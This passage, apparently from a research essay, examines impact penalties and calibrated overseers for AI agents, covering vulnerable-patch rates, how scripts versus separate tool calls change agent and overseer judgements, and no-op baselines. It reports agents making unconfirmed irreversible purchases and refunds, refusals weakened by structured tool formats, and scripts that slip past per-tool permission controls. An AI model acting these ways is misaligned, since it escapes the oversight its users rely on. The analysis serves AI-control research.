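Overman and Bayati observed this kind of adjustment when they varied the number of overseers. More overseers made the penalties larger, but λ fell to compensate. With a target of 10 percent, the rate of vulnerable patches was 12.2 percent with one overseer and 9.7 percent with ten. Duplicating only the overseer that watches for deletions, however, would change the penalty for deleting relative to that for other actions.

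The method also omits the per-state scale that Turner and colleagues divided by, on the grounds that λ will be tuned anyway. But λ is a single number for all the states the agent meets at about the same time, so it can replace the scale only if the scale is similar across those states.

Suppose an agent alternates between two jobs. In the first, a harmful action is 1 point more useful than the baseline and has a penalty of 1, so λ must stay near 1. In the second, a harmless action is 2 points more useful and also has a penalty of 1, so the agent takes it. If splitting the second action into calls raises its total penalty to 4, and the system judges the calls together, the action scores 2 − 4 = −2 and the agent stops doing that job. The controller doesn't correct this, because it responds only to losses and leaving harmless work undone causes none. A regulariser that varies by state, like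 the one by Mohammadpour and colleagues, could give the two jobs different weights.

Calibration handles changes over time better. In one test, the chance of a planted vulnerability jumped from 20 to 80 percent for 100 issues. With a target of 5 percent, the method let through 6.1 percent during that period, while a majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2 percent.

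The guarantee applies per decision, whatever the decision's size. In the software experiment, a decision means choosing a whole patch, and in the text games it means choosing one move. If a task takes five calls and 5 percent of calls go wrong, up to 25 percent of tasks could contain a bad call, or 23 percent if the errors are independent. A designer who wants at most 5 percent of these tasks to go wrong in the long run could set the target at 1 percent per call. But a script that deletes 500 files counts as one decision, with a loss of at most 1.

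### When the format changes the agent

Real models don't always judge the same plan equally well in both formats, though the folder example assumes that the agent and overseer do. Patel and colleagues had 14 models make the same function calls either separately or from a Python script. Eleven were at least as accurate with scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2 to 82.8 percent, but the older GPT-4o fell from 81.9 to 55.0 percent, largely because it wrote line breaks incorrectly.

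*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with 60 tools on 174 tasks in a simulated software company. When the agents could combine those tools in programs, the median number of calls per task fell from 14.0 to 8.8. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 44.9 to 52.9 percent, while GPT-5.5's stayed at about 45 percent. With an unrestricted command line instead, the two models scored 69.4 and 67.1 percent, respectively. But a command line lets an agent do things that the 60 tools don't, so only the first comparison is close to a pure redescription of the action space.

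Format can also affect an overseer's judgement. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a request was safe before acting on it. The agents refused 45.0 percent of harmful requests on average when the judging step used the usual structured descriptions of the available tools, and 70.6 percent when it used plain-text descriptions of the same tools. In one model whose internal activity Pan and colleagues examined, the structured format consistently weakened the signal associated with refusal for harmful requests, but not for harmless ones. If overseers' scores shift in the same uneven way, adjusting λ can't fully correct them.

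An agent's behavior can depend even on what its tools are called. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes models trained to ask for confirmation before taking irreversible actions with office tools. On unfamiliar shopping tools, one such model made 24 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, compared with 7 before training. The researchers conclude that the training had tied the habit of asking for confirmation to the names of the office tools.

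Their test environment suggests a way to make a penalty less dependent on format. Each tool declares what it reads and changes and whether the change is reversible, and a program replays the agent's calls to check the final state. This works for both separate calls and scripts, so a penalty based on the declared effects could treat them alike. A script must still pause before an irreversible call so the user can confirm it. Without such declarations, scripts can hide what an agent is doing. *DADL* (2026) notes that when agents submit code through a general "execute" tool, permissions for individual tools can no longer be managed from outside.

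### Doing nothing in words

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest an empty string as one way for an AI to do nothing. In the folder example, an empty reply after two calls leaves the files in the holding folder, with a score of 4. Compared with that outcome, finishing the job has a penalty of 5, and putting everything back as it was has a penalty of 4.

A refusal leaves the folder in the same state but tells the owner that the job isn't done. Handing over to a person may change the folder, depending on what the person does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for a related reference value, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. At the start of the folder task, the options compare as follows:

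| What happens after the no-op | Baseline score | Penalty for the sorting script | Penalty for the deletion script |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder stays as it is | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| A person sorts it | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| A person deletes the old files | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Asking the user a question can lead to any of these rows, so the overseer has to predict the user's answer. Asking is often the sensible choice, but none of the trained models in *Small agents should know what their tools do* learned to ask which of two people with the same first name the user meant.

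Agents are also poor at choosing inaction. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of similar tasks and found an average accuracy of 80.6 percent when they should act but 59.1 percent when they should abstain. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that explicitly allowing agents to quit made them safer with little loss of helpfulness. It suggests that future agents choose between asking for clarification, requesting permission and ending the task. Overman and Bayati's method always lists the baseline, so the agent doesn't have to think of it.

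The paper also tests four ways of choosing the baseline in the software experiment. With a target of 10 percent, between 9.8 and 11.1 percent of chosen patches were vulnerable. The paper concludes that the method is robust to this choice, but it reports only the share of vulnerable patches, which the controller is designed to hold steady. It does not report how many issues each version solved.

The guarantee still needs a baseline that is harmless in every state. In the paper's gridworld experiment, an agent crosses a landscape where animals appear and disappear, and the baseline is to stay put. A step counts as harmful if the agent ends it in a cell with an animal, so staying put can cause a loss when an animal appears in the agent's cell. In that case, even a very large λ doesn't prevent harm.
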